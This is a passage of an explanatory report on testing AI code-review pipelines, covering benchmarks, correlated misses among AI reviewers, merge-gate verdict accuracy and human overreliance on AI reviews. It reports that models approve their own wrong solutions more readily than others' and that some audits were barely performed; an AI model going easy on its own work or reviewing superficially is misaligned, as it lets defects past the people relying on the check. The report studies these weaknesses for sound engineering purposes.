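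The audit may also have been easier than it sounds. The reviewer started from a list of what the paper calls "modified files". If these are the files the fix changed, the list showed roughly where the flaw was.

The judge, GPT-5.5, adds more uncertainty because it graded its own findings along with the other models', and nobody has compared its verdicts with human ones on a large scale. In the first pull request test, it returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's cases but only one each of GPT-5.5's and Opus's. If all seven were correct detections, Sonnet would have found 20 of the 40 vulnerabilities instead of 13, almost as many as GPT-5.5's 21.

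Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also read the traces, which record every file an agent opened and every search it made. The traces show that the same score can have different causes. Opus often barely looked, making fewer than five tool calls in 21 of its 31 misses on pull requests. Sonnet averaged 25 calls but tended to accept nearby safeguards too easily, such as by seeing a permission check on one function and assuming that a neighbouring function had the same protection.

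GPT-5.5 had a gap in its knowledge. In three audits it opened a file whose use of SnakeYAML, a library for reading configuration files, could let an attacker run code, and it reported nothing. Telling Opus to read more would probably help, but GPT-5.5 had already read the right file, so a specific rule or an ordinary security scanner would be a better remedy for it.

Some of Sonnet's misses in the audits were hardly failures. In repositories where it missed the known flaw, it reported an average of five other problems. In one case, the known flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service, and Sonnet reported missing permission checks in five related parts. It got no credit for these, though they may well be real vulnerabilities.

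All three models consistently failed to recognise library versions with published vulnerabilities and data fields that only employees should see. They also consistently missed errors in business rules, ways to exhaust a system's resources, and attacks that pass through several services. If most of the flaws in a test set involve permissions, a higher overall score could hide a reviewer's failure to catch any of these other kinds.

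### A test plan for one team

The best starting point is a team's own past defects, traced to the pull requests that introduced them. The team should set aside the most recent ones, adjust its instructions using only the older ones, and score the final set-up on those it held back. Defects that escaped earlier checks are a difficult sample, so it makes sense to add some that people caught in review. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, did this with comments by trusted reviewers, as Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, describes. (LangChain's benchmark and GitHub's merely share a name.)

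With 40 defects, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points in either direction. With 100 it is about 10, and with 400 about 5. Few teams have 400 well-documented defects, so most can detect only large differences.

The test should run the whole pipeline and record which stage misses or drops each defect. Suppose the merge gate stops 60 of 100 defective changes. The team needs better specialist reviewers if they found only 60 of the defects, but a better filter if they found 90 and the coordinator dropped 30. The team can also run the pipeline on the code as it was just after each fix. A reviewer that still reports the repaired flaw has probably raised a false alarm.

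Planted defects can cover problems too rare to appear in the team's records. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest that security engineers write deliberately insecure pull requests for real repositories and never merge them, so the team knows exactly what is wrong and where. But planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Jai makes this criticism of a benchmark by the vendor Qodo, which used a language model to invent the bugs. A team should therefore report results for planted and past defects separately.

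A team can also use planted defects to test a revision loop, by letting the AI author respond to the findings and checking whether the defect is still there when the gate accepts the change. Public tests for repeated review are starting to appear. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) presents 2,269 tasks in which the reviewer receives the current diff and the discussion from earlier rounds.

Past and planted defects can't show how many unknown defects are passing through now. For that, experienced engineers have to examine a random sample of the changes that the pipeline approved. Suppose it approved 5,000 changes last month and stopped 250 with real defects. The engineers examine 200 of the approved changes and find a serious defect in six, or 3 percent. That suggests about 150 defective changes among the 5,000, so

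recall ≈ 250 / (250 + 150) = 62.5%

With only six defects in the sample, the true share of defective changes could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, which puts recall between 44 and 78 percent. The engineers will also overlook some defects, so true recall is probably lower than their estimate. Even if a sample of 200 changes contains no defects, up to about 1.5 percent of the rest could still be defective, or roughly 75 changes a month.

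The team should repeat the tests after every change of model or instructions, and from time to time even if it has changed nothing. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found eight sudden shifts in the daily scores of six review tools, and five of these coincided with updates the vendors had announced. Airbnb's researchers note that the model names they used don't refer to fixed versions, so a provider could change a model's behaviour without Airbnb changing anything.

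A comparison is more informative when the old and new versions run on the same defects. Suppose the old model catches 60 of 100 defects and the new one catches 64. If 12 defects were caught only by the new model and eight only by the old one, the improvement could easily be luck, because 20 coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. The team should still read the eight defects that only the old model caught before switching. If six of them are missing permission checks, the new model may be the worse choice for that codebase, even though it catches more defects overall.

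## Whether several AI reviewers are better than one

In the comparison of an old and a new model, the old one caught 60 of 100 defects and the new one caught 64. They had 52 of these in common, so a team that ran both would catch 72. If the two models' misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 14 defects (0.40 × 0.36 × 100), and together they would have caught about 86. The actual total is lower because the models miss the same defects more often than they would by chance.

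### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they always miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 30 percent. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *q*,

share missed by both = q² + φ × q × (1 − q)

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With φ = 0.3, the pair misses

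0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.153

or about 15 percent of defects.

In Song's experiment with planted errors, each of two reviews by the same model missed about 47 percent of the errors, and the two together missed 38 percent. This puts φ, the correlation between their misses, at roughly 0.65. With that correlation, a second reviewer would reduce the misses in the first example from 30 to 23 percent, compared with 9 percent if the reviewers' misses were independent.

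Agreement among correlated reviewers is also weaker evidence than it appears. Under a standard formula for averaging correlated votes, three votes with a correlation of 0.65 are worth about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.65), or 1.3 independent votes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that even models from different companies can give correlated votes, because they may read an ambiguous instruction in the same way or all lack the same information about the repository.

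Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers share nothing, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the defects are easy and each reviewer misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50 percent. Each reviewer then misses 30 percent overall. Even if two reviewers work independently on every defect, both miss (0.1² + 0.5²) / 2, or 13 percent, of the defects, so φ, the correlation between their misses, is about 0.19.

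### Programs written independently

The worry that redundant checks will fail together is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and a majority vote determines the output. This should make software very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a version of a missile-defence program without communicating. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

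*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. It combined 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages in 69 set-ups, and each set-up wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further inputs, there were 429 cases where at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

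Changing the model or programming language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometric error. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

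Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so voting improves on a typical program by much less than the drop from 387 to 131. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and about 87 percent of the groups with no failures contained at least two of those 27.

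A vote among programs protects well against one unusually bad member, but not against a mistake that most members make. Code review has one advantage over N-version programming, because a coordinator can keep a finding that only one reviewer reported, while a majority vote would discard it.

### More reviewers on the same pull requests

Yang and colleagues tested several ways of adding review to GPT-5.6 Sol on CRBugBench, their collection of real pull requests with known bugs. In self-refinement, a second agent improves the first agent's review. In a pool, an orchestrator combines three or five independent reviews. A mixed pool takes its three reviews from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With sub-agents, the orchestrator picks directions to explore and delegates them.

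The table gives the share of bugs found in the top five findings. The costs are averages of the published figures for the two sets of bugs:

| Set-up | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Self-refinement | 67.1% | 52.0% | $3.62 |
| Pool of three, same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Pool of five, same model | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
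| Pool of three, mixed models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Sub-agents | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |
| One review, comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

The comprehensive prompt, which asks for more findings, ranked by severity, matched or beat the pools and cost less than the original review. It finished in 5.6 to 8.1 minutes, while the pool of five took 22 to 29. Across all the multi-agent set-ups, detection rose by an average of 2.8 points and cost rose 3.7-fold. Each set contains about 500 bugs, so a difference of one or two points is five or ten bugs and could be chance.

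With sub-agents, the system scored 3.7 points lower on bugs people had caught in review and 6.0 points higher on bugs they had missed. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the sub-agents investigated less obvious parts of the change, and the orchestrator left out simpler problems to make room for their findings, since its final reviews were hardly longer than a single agent's. This set-up is the closest of those tested to a pipeline of specialists, but the orchestrator made up the sub-agents' directions for each change, so the result doesn't show how fixed specialists with carefully written instructions would perform.

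Mixing models did slightly worse than repeating GPT-5.6 Sol, though the differences were small. On the bugs caught before merging, the mixed pool also scored lower than Opus 4.8 alone, which found 70.0 percent. If the pool included a review of similar quality, this suggests that the orchestrator lost useful findings when it combined the reviews. The mixed pool's final reviews averaged only 2.9 findings on these bugs, close to the 2.7 of a single review. The results therefore depend on how well the orchestrator merges reviews as well as on how much the models' misses differ. A fairer test of diversity would also count every bug that appeared in any of the three original reviews.

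People complement the agents better than other agents do. The original human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 together caught 82.1 percent of the bugs, fairly close to the 86 percent expected if their misses were independent. Their misses probably overlap more than this, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody noticed.

A smaller test also found little benefit from a second pass. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran a pipeline of models from different companies three times on each of eight planted defects. In two versions of the pipeline, the second pass kept every catch from the first and added three in one version and two in the other, all on the same defect. The first passes of these versions used identical prompts but caught the planted defect in 15 and 20 of their 24 runs, respectively, so chance made a bigger difference than the second pass did. Some of Kwon's comparisons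 looked statistically significant until the analysis stopped treating repeated runs on the same defect as independent.

### Deciding whether work is correct

A merge gate needs a verdict as well as a list of problems. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests how well models can give that verdict. The benchmark, from Amazon, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request describes a change the projects' developers made. An agent works on each request in a fresh conversation, building on the code left by its earlier work. Hidden tests check the program after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

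The models completed about 95 percent of requests when they built on the developers' own code. When they worked through a whole chain of requests alone, the final program passed all the tests 51 percent of the time. Much of this drop is ordinary compounding, since twenty requests at 95 percent each give only a 36 percent chance of no mistakes. But mistakes also make later work harder: when the previous request had failed, the next one failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request did on the developers' code. When the agents' earlier code had passed the tests, they built on it almost as well as on human code.

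Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent could catch the mistakes before the next request. They took 109 pairs of solutions from each of ten models. Each pair contained a wrong and a correct solution to the same request. All ten models then reviewed every solution without knowing which model had written it, which made 21,800 reviews. The reviewers could write and run tests, and they had to accept, reject or abstain.

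Youden's J summarises the results in one number:

J = share of wrong solutions rejected + share of correct solutions accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer scores 1. One that accepts everything scores 0, as does one that decides by tossing a coin. These are the results for six of the ten reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
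| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |

No model did better than 0.15. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted nearly everything, while the GPT models rejected a large share of good and bad work alike. Overall, the verdicts were right 53 percent of the time.

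The models were also more lenient with their own solutions, which matters to the many organisations in LeadDev's survey whose agents review their own code. Using a different model as the reviewer made the review stricter but not much more accurate. The three GPT models each accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong solutions, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models'. They also rejected 45 to 61 percent of other models' correct solutions, compared with 14 to 34 percent of their own.

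More reviewers of this quality would help only a little. Suppose three reviewers are each as good as Opus 5.5, their errors are independent, and any one of them can block a solution. They would stop

1 − 0.770³ ≈ 54% of wrong solutions

1 − 0.922³ ≈ 22% of correct solutions

which gives a J of about 0.33. Correlated errors would lower it.

### Why good bug finders give poor verdicts

Opus 5 caught 72 percent of known bugs on CRBugBench but accepted 89 percent of wrong solutions in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. These results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities.

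Every change in CRBugBench contains a bug, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reviewer can recognise a change that is ready to merge. Suppose a reviewer reports at least one real problem in 80 percent of faulty changes, but also in 75 percent of changes that meet their requirements. Even if all its findings were correct, a gate that blocks a change on any finding would have a J of only 0.05.

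Almost any code contains something to improve, so a verdict also depends on judging which problems matter. A reviewer can find a real but minor flaw in both the wrong and the correct solution and give both the same verdict. To accept a change, the reviewer has to conclude that no serious defect remains, whereas finding one bug is enough to score on CRBugBench.

The errors in the wrong solutions were probably also unusually hard to spot. Agents had submitted these solutions as finished, often after their own tests passed, so the mistakes an agent notices easily were already gone. A reviewer with similar habits would tend to overlook the rest. In a pipeline where an AI author tests its own code before review, the reviewer is left with much the same kinds of defects.

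### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also gave the agents reliable feedback. Whenever a request left its own or an earlier request's tests failing, the agent received a message that verification had failed, without any detail, and had one chance to repair the code. Only the last request in a chain got no such chance. The average share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. This table shows four of the ten models, with each result given first without and then with the message:

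| Model | Chains completed | New test failures repaired by the next request | Chains where working behaviour broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% → 73.9% | 30% → 60% | 21.1% → 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% → 68.6% | 16% → 49% | 31.8% → 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% → 46.8% | 12% → 31% | 43.2% → 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% → 44.6% | 22% → 36% | 41.1% → 50.0% |

Across the ten models, the gain in completed chains ranged from 1 to 22 points, though for three models it could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point by 3 to 9 points, but the increase was statistically clear for only four models. Each repair started in a new conversation, so the agent had to work out what the code did before changing it.

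Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 percent of its mistakes in one round when the message named the failing tests, compared with 16.8 percent when the message was bare. It repaired only 28.8 percent even when the bare message was repeated for up to four rounds. But repair rounds with named tests also broke something that worked more often, in 12 percent of rounds compared with 7.2 percent for the bare message.

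The messages came from hidden tests that had the right answers, so their benefit is the most that a bare verdict could achieve. Messages from an AI reviewer with a J of 0.15 would be far less reliable. Occasional false alarms did little harm in a separate experiment on 100 chains, where the agents kept the conversation in which they had written the code. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit.

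### Agents find each other's bugs

Agents from different companies also look for similar things. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then audited the old code. This is harder than reviewing a pull request, because nothing shows the models where to look.

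The best model found 20.8 percent of the bugs, and at most 8.1 percent of any model's findings matched one of them. But a panel of AI judges confirmed that 84 percent of the unmatched findings it checked were real. People who graded a sample agreed with the panel 93 percent of the time, excluding cases that either found inconclusive.

The models mostly found different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong calculations or comparisons made up 18.5 percent of the models' findings but 9.9 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle a type of input it was supposed to support made up 7.7 percent of the models' findings and 18 percent of the fixes. Even among bugs of the same type, findings from repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes.

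Other models also tended to find the same bugs as Luna. They found 87 percent of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5 percent of those that no Luna run had found. If the models had picked bugs of each type at random, they would have found 12 to 17 percent of each group.

Five runs of the model Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7 percent of the maintainers' bugs, up from an average of 15.9 percent for one run. If the runs had been independent, they would have found about 58 percent (1 − 0.841⁵). A team that adds runs can expect to find a few more rare bugs, but it should look elsewhere for the missing cases that agents seldom report. Maintainers may learn about those from users or by trying the program.

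Agreement is still useful for sorting findings. Findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs matched a maintainer's fix 10.5 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for findings from a single run. However, a coordinator that keeps only findings the reviewers agree on will favour bugs that any one reviewer was likely to find.

### The case for an outside reference

Zietsman (2026) argues that adding AI reviewers is circular unless they have something to compare the code with. The argument has three steps:

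1. If nobody has stated what the code should do, a reviewer can only check whether it is consistent with itself.
2. A reviewer from the same family as the author is likely to have similar gaps in its knowledge, so it will accept the same wrong assumptions.
3. A reviewer from another family may have different gaps, but it still doesn't know what the team wanted.

Zietsman concludes that a team should first write executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can test. For example, the test in which one customer requests another's invoice exposes the missing ownership check whichever model wrote the code. AI reviewers would check what these tests can't cover, such as the program's structure.

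Zietsman's own experiments support part of this. In the first, Claude reviewed five functions with familiar bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and caught every bug in every run without a specification. The circularity is therefore only partial, because a reviewer can also check code against general knowledge of programming.

Using several AI reviewers works less well for specialised rules. A third experiment tested four AI reviewers on five bugs that break industry-specific conventions, and each reviewer checked every function five times. All four missed an error in a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every run. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude said the swapped values were correct in all five runs, and two other reviewers also missed the error, but Gemini caught it every time.

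The prepared tests caught all the bugs, as expected, because their author already knew what the bugs were. A team writing a specification in advance may forget the rule that the code later breaks. Each experiment used only five functions, so the detection rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. The experiments do show that a written rule can help catch bugs. In the second one, Zietsman found that the comments in the code stated the conventions, so the reviewer could check the code against them. With neutral comments, Claude missed one of the five bugs in every run and another in one run out of five.

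Clear requirements don't guarantee good tests either. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a request's specification alone. Only 30 to 56 percent of the test suites passed the developers' correct code. The others would have blocked a good change, perhaps because a test depended on a detail that the specification left open.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had better results. They planted 46 faults in three services and compared tests written by the agent that had built the software with tests written by a separate agent, which worked from the specification in a fresh context. The separate agent's tests caught more of the faults and rarely required the wrong behaviour. Using a verifier from another provider did not increase detection further. The benefit seems to have come from keeping the builder's earlier choices out of the verifier's context, which a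 team can do without buying a second model.

### Whether different models are enough

Defenders of mixed ensembles can reply that different models catch each other's mistakes. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a paper on mathematical proofs, describes 12 occasions when AI verifiers judged an attempt to solve an open problem. A Gemini verifier approved three attempts that a GPT verifier rejected. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times.

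But a system with only the GPT verifier would also have avoided all three announcements. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini was the best reviewer instead. It caught four of the five bugs, and adding the other three reviewers caught no more. A majority vote would have discarded the aircraft bug, which only Gemini noticed. The best argument for mixing models is therefore that a team usually doesn't know in advance which model will miss a given bug. Mixing them helps block defects only if one well-founded objection can stop a change.

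Using several AI reviewers doesn't protect against gaps that all the models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that grading errors were correlated across companies and across two kinds of AI judge, and upgrading to each company's more expensive models did not remove the correlation.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) compares different models directly with different evidence. In its experiment, two verifiers judged proposed actions by consulting data that could be out of date or otherwise wrong, and an action went ahead only if both approved. The researchers varied whether the verifiers used the same model and whether they read the same source. These are the shares of unsafe proposals that both verifiers approved:

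| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by about 11. Kwon cites the result as 62.9 versus 22.9 percent, but the lower figure comes from verifiers that differed in both source and model. The same-model figure of 33.3 percent isolates the effect of the source, which is still large.

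The advantage depended on the second source being sound. When the shared source was out of date, giving different models an independent source cut their approvals of unsafe proposals from 81.7 to 7.3 percent. When all the sources were degraded, different models with different sources still approved 41.4 percent. The experiment was designed around faulty data, which favours a second source, and it did not involve pull requests. In code review, a second source might be a test result, a requirement or a record from the running program.

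Such evidence isn't necessarily statistically independent of the judges' votes. On two sets of programming tasks, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 between test results and an AI judge's votes, compared with 0.28 between two judges. The paper also notes that an average correlation can be a poor guide to usefulness. Replacing one vote in a panel changes the decision only when the panel is one vote away from the opposite result. A test that agrees with the judges on every easy case can therefore still be useful if it corrects them on the close ones.

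On the current evidence, a team that can fund only one improvement should first try a more thorough prompt, which gave most of the models tested a gain comparable to that from a pool of reviewers, at almost no extra cost. After that, the team will probably gain more from giving a reviewer new evidence than from adding another reviewer that reads the same diff. On the invoice page, a second model might flag the missing ownership check, or it might, like the first, treat any logged-in customer as allowed to read any invoice. A sentence in the requirements stating who may read an invoice would settle the question.

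## What people do with the AI's verdict

Suppose the invoice page has passed the pipeline and a colleague has to sign it off. Depending on the system, the colleague sees one summary comment or a ranked list of findings attached to lines of code, perhaps with the AI's approval. They usually don't see the findings that a filter dropped. A clean result also doesn't show how thoroughly the security reviewer checked the code. The reviewer may have traced how the company assigns invoice numbers, or it may have opened no files, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on 12 of the 40 vulnerable pull requests in Airbnb's test.

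Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at a large multinational software company what they do with AI comments on changes they review. Eighty-nine percent check whether the comments are valid or relevant, 57 percent use them to understand the change or decide where to look, and only 4 percent mostly ignore them. But developers who check the comments may not check the code without any, which is where a defect the AI missed usually is.

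### Starting from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI review changes what people find. They took six small programs, each in Java and Python, and planted 48 problems across the 12 versions. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, but some were plain errors, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. Twenty-nine developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, then reviewed the programs with no help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the last review themselves but told the developers it came from an AI.

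The results cover 72 reviews, 24 for each condition:

| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but they did not report more of the planted ones. The additional problems were mostly minor. On a scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted problems an average severity of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4's other findings.

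GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average. If the developers had searched for the remaining 58 percent as successfully as the unaided group did, they would have found about

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%

The developers found 50 percent. Overlap may explain part of the gap, because GPT-4 probably caught many of the problems that people also find easily. But the developers also seem to have searched less. They kept about seven of GPT-4's findings, added fewer than five of their own, and commented mainly on lines that GPT-4 had already marked.

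Even the review that listed every planted problem saved developers no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of AI review made them more confident.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current reviewer would flag more serious defects. That could make the attention problem worse, since people have less reason to search elsewhere when the AI seldom misses anything. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own, but developers may not like that. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that gave its review at the start with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to get the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change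 was.

OpenAI had reported a more encouraging result earlier in 2024, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did alone. They were contractors who evaluated answers for use in training, so they weren't deciding whether to merge a change into a product they would have to maintain.

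### One company before and after

The appliance maker Beko introduced an AI reviewer, also based on GPT-4, in November 2023. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, analysed 4,335 pull requests from three of its software projects, 1,568 of them opened after the tool arrived. Developers marked 73.8 percent of the AI's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. The effects on speed and on human comments varied a great deal:

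| Project | Average time to close, before | Average time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The overall figures suggest that AI review slowed the work and left human review much as it was, but in project 2, pull requests closed in half the time and human comments fell by more than three-quarters. The AI may have dealt with the routine problems and left people little to add, or people may have stopped looking. Cihan and colleagues did not measure how many defects got through, so their data can't settle this. One developer in their survey worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot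 would have written it."

The study also had no comparison group, and much of the data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday.

### How presentation and habit affect approval

How an AI presents its verdict affects whether people follow it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed nine small Python pull requests to 34 people who could program, about half of them working developers. Each person saw some pull requests with only a recommendation to accept or reject, some with a list of reasons added, and some with both the reasons and explanations attached to particular pieces of code added.

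| What people saw | Followed the recommendation | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 3.77 |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations in the code | 77% | 3.99 |

People trusted the fullest version most but followed it less often than the version with reasons alone (77 percent versus 89 percent). Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to disagree with. All the comments that questioned the AI's reasoning came from people who had seen the full explanations. However, the difference could be due to chance, and a programming error made some pairings of pull requests and presentations more common than others.

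Every AI recommendation in the experiment was correct, meaning it matched the project's actual decision. The experiment therefore can't show whether a short list of plausible reasons would be just as persuasive when the AI is wrong.

Habit may matter more than presentation. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests on GitHub over seven months in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and the average number of code comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

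Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to approving and inspected the code less. But the agents also received updates during those months, and if the updates improved their code, it would be sensible to approve it more often. The strongest evidence for habit is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This is partly to be expected, though, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to complain about, however carefully they read it.

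*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, gives some reason to doubt that people automatically read AI code less carefully. Reviewers read human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as AI-generated. They gave the labelled parts the same scrutiny as the rest and spent more time on them. But each session lasted an hour, and participants knew their eyes were being tracked, so the experiment doesn't test how carefully people review code after hundreds of pull requests.

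Developers report both benefits and worries. In the survey by Newman and colleagues of 2,590 people in July and August 2026, 78 percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 percent said it had made them worse. Yet 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54 percent said AI comments missed some important problems at least half the time. Others trust AI reviews too little. One engineer said that developers who see an AI review of their code conclude that nobody has really reviewed it.

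People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't, probably because a heavy load pushes people to use AI. Overreliance was among the four most severe problems that developers reported with AI review, and the only one of the four for which they offered no helpful strategy.

### What a clean result is worth

Take 1,000 changes, 200 of which contain a defect. Suppose the pipeline flags 72 percent of the defective changes, close to Claude Opus 5's detection rate on the open-source half of CRBugBench, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. It flags 144 defective changes and misses 56. It also flags 80 good changes and passes 720. So 776 changes get a clean result, and the share of them that still hide a defect is

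56 / (56 + 720) = 7.2%

The clean result has cut the risk from 20 percent to about 7 percent. On private code the benefit may be smaller. If detection drops by 25.5 percentage points, the largest fall that Yang and colleagues may have measured on private repositories, the pipeline flags 46 percent of defective changes and misses 108. The share is then

108 / (108 + 720) = 13.0%

The risk that remains after a clean result also depends on how many changes are defective to begin with. If only 5 percent are, a change that the stronger pipeline passes has a 1.6 percent chance of being defective. The person signing off rarely knows which situation applies, because the screen looks the same in all of them.

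A clean AI review can be almost uninformative. When Cuadron and Gupta had models judge finished work by other agents, Opus 5 accepted 88.9 percent of the wrong solutions and rejected 2.8 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, if 20 percent of changes were defective before review, about 18.6 percent of the accepted ones would be defective. However, the mistakes in this test were probably harder to spot than most, because the agents that made them had already missed them.

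These calculations leave out the person. Suppose a careful human reviewer catches half of all defective changes and authors repair everything that the AI or the human reviewer catches. This table shows how many of the 200 defective changes would then merge:

| What people do with changes that passed | AI flags 72% | AI flags 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Read them as carefully as before | 28 | 54 |
| Catch half as many defects as before | 42 | 81 |
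| Approve them without reading | 56 | 108 |

Without AI, careful human review would let 100 through. The stronger pipeline lets fewer through even if people approve every clean result unread, though they lose a good part of the possible benefit. With the weaker pipeline, approving clean results unread lets 108 through, so the team would have been better off without the AI.

The first row is also optimistic because it assumes that people catch the AI's misses as often as they catch other defects. In CRBugBench, people had caught only 36 percent of the bugs that Opus 5 missed. At that rate, careful reading would let through about 36 defective changes instead of 28.

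People would understandably read less carefully after AI review because the remaining defects are rarer. Without AI, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 changes finds a defective one about every ten changes. After the stronger pipeline has filtered them, the reviewer reads about 28 clean changes for each defective one. At 15 minutes per change, that's roughly seven hours per defect. That time is worth spending to catch a defect that exposes every customer's invoices, but not to catch a misleading error message. A team that can't read everything carefully should therefore choose what to read by how much damage a defect could do, even when the AI has found nothing.

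### People and agents together

The best argument for keeping both human and AI reviewers is that they catch more bugs between them than either does alone. On CRBugBench, the original human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 caught 82.1 percent of the bugs between them, compared with 71.9 percent for Opus 5 alone and 50 percent for the human reviewers alone.

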